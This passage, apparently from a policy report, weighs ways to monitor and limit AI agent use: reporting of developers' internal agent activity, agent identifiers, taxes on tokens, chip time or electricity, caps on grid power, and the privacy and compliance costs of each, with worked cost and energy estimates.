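Frontier developers are their own largest users, so checks on customers would miss some of the most intensive agent use. A regulator could instead extend the existing summaries of internal risk to include the tokens agents use, the hours they run and the largest number active at once. Developers can evidently collect such data, since Johnston and colleagues measured how long Codex ran for each OpenAI employee.

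Developers could reasonably object that these figures would show competitors how fast their research is moving. Confidential filing would mostly address that concern. Delay is a harder problem, because OpenAI's use of coding agents has been doubling roughly every month, and at that rate it could grow eightfold between two quarterly reports. Requiring developers to report within days of crossing a set level would reveal such growth sooner.

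An agent identifier is a label that an agent presents to the websites and services it uses. It can name the operator, the model or a contact for complaints. If an agent placed thousands of false orders, the shop could use the identifier to trace whoever was responsible, however little electricity the agent used.

Identifiers are less useful for estimating resource use, because a register wouldn't show how busy each agent is. It is also unclear what should count as one agent. The engineer in Vartziotis and colleagues' study had 106 subagents complete tasks for a single user, and a register could count this as 1 agent or 107.

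People with bad intentions could leave the identifier out or copy someone else's. Services could refuse agents without identifiers, but this would also shut out hobbyists and give whoever issues the identifiers considerable power. Identifiers therefore seem most useful where an agent already needs permission to act, such as in banking.

### Taxes and limits on power

A tax on tokens would be easy for providers to collect. At 10 cents per million tokens, the 40 quadrillion tokens that providers were processing each quarter would raise about $16 billion a year, if use didn't change. But a flat rate would fall hardest on the cheapest models. It would add $1 to the cost of the example agent's shift, which is 14% of the bill on Claude Fable 5.2, 44% on GPT-6.2 Sol and more than six times the bill on Luna. It would also charge as much for a cache read as for a newly written token, although the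 two use very different amounts of computation.

A tax set as a percentage of the bill avoids both problems. It would not cover agents that companies run on their own chips, including developers' internal agents, unless the law assigned a price to that use. Owners could also move their accounts to a country without the tax.

Taxing chip time would cover internal use. A tax of $1 per hour on each Blackwell chip would add about 14 cents to the cost of a shift on a model the size of Kimi K2.6, or about 54 cents on one that needs 3.75 times as much hardware. Moving chips to avoid the tax would be harder than moving accounts. The tax would also fall on training, weather forecasting and medical research, so a government that wanted to discourage only agents would need records of what each chip was doing.

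An electricity tax would barely affect the number of agents. Even if it doubled a price of 16.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, an agent's shift would cost only about 9 cents more. Buyers can't get around a limit on the amount of power by paying a little extra. For this reason, and because new power supply takes years to build, some people suggest using grid connections and permits to slow the growth of AI.

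Such a limit would control growth in total computing, but not how companies divide it between training, chatbots and agents. A 1-gigawatt site that switched from training to running agents could support about 14.5 million example agents that never idle, with no change in its metered power use. The switch could take days, while a new grid connection takes years. A power limit would also make chips scarcer for everyone, which would probably favour the companies that can pay most. It could push developers to build their own power plants or move abroad.

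### Privacy and compliance costs

Token records can be sensitive even if they contain no text. Hourly totals for one person could show when they work, sleep or go on holiday. Monthly totals for large accounts reveal much less and would be enough to track growth. Agent identifiers carry a greater privacy risk, because websites could combine their records to follow one person's agent from site to site. An issuer could reduce this risk by giving the agent a different identifier for each website and keeping the link to its owner private unless a court asked for it.

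Businesses have their own reasons for secrecy. The EU keeps the figures for individual data centres confidential and publishes only national and EU totals. It also lets operators that house other companies' servers collect figures from those customers anonymously, which protects the customers but prevents the regulator from learning which of them uses the power. DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* (2026) notes that keeping these data confidential has already caused several difficulties.

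Reporting monthly token totals should cost a model provider little because its billing system already contains them. The provider would have to mark which tokens came from agents, and companies would need a common definition of agent tokens. If the provider also reported the electricity used by the machines that process the tokens, an auditor could check the totals. For instance, processing 10 trillion tokens a day with the example agent's mix should take about 23 MW at 55 Wh per million tokens, with a range of 8 to 42 MW. If the provider's serving machines drew 100 MW, it would have to explain the difference.

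Checking every small customer would be much more expensive relative to what they pay. A $20 identity check would use up a month's revenue from a basic subscription. A spending threshold would exempt most people, but it would also determine which agents the rule covered. Before reaching a threshold of $1 million a year, an account could run about 90 of the never-idle example agents at $1 per million tokens, or about 5,700 on Luna.
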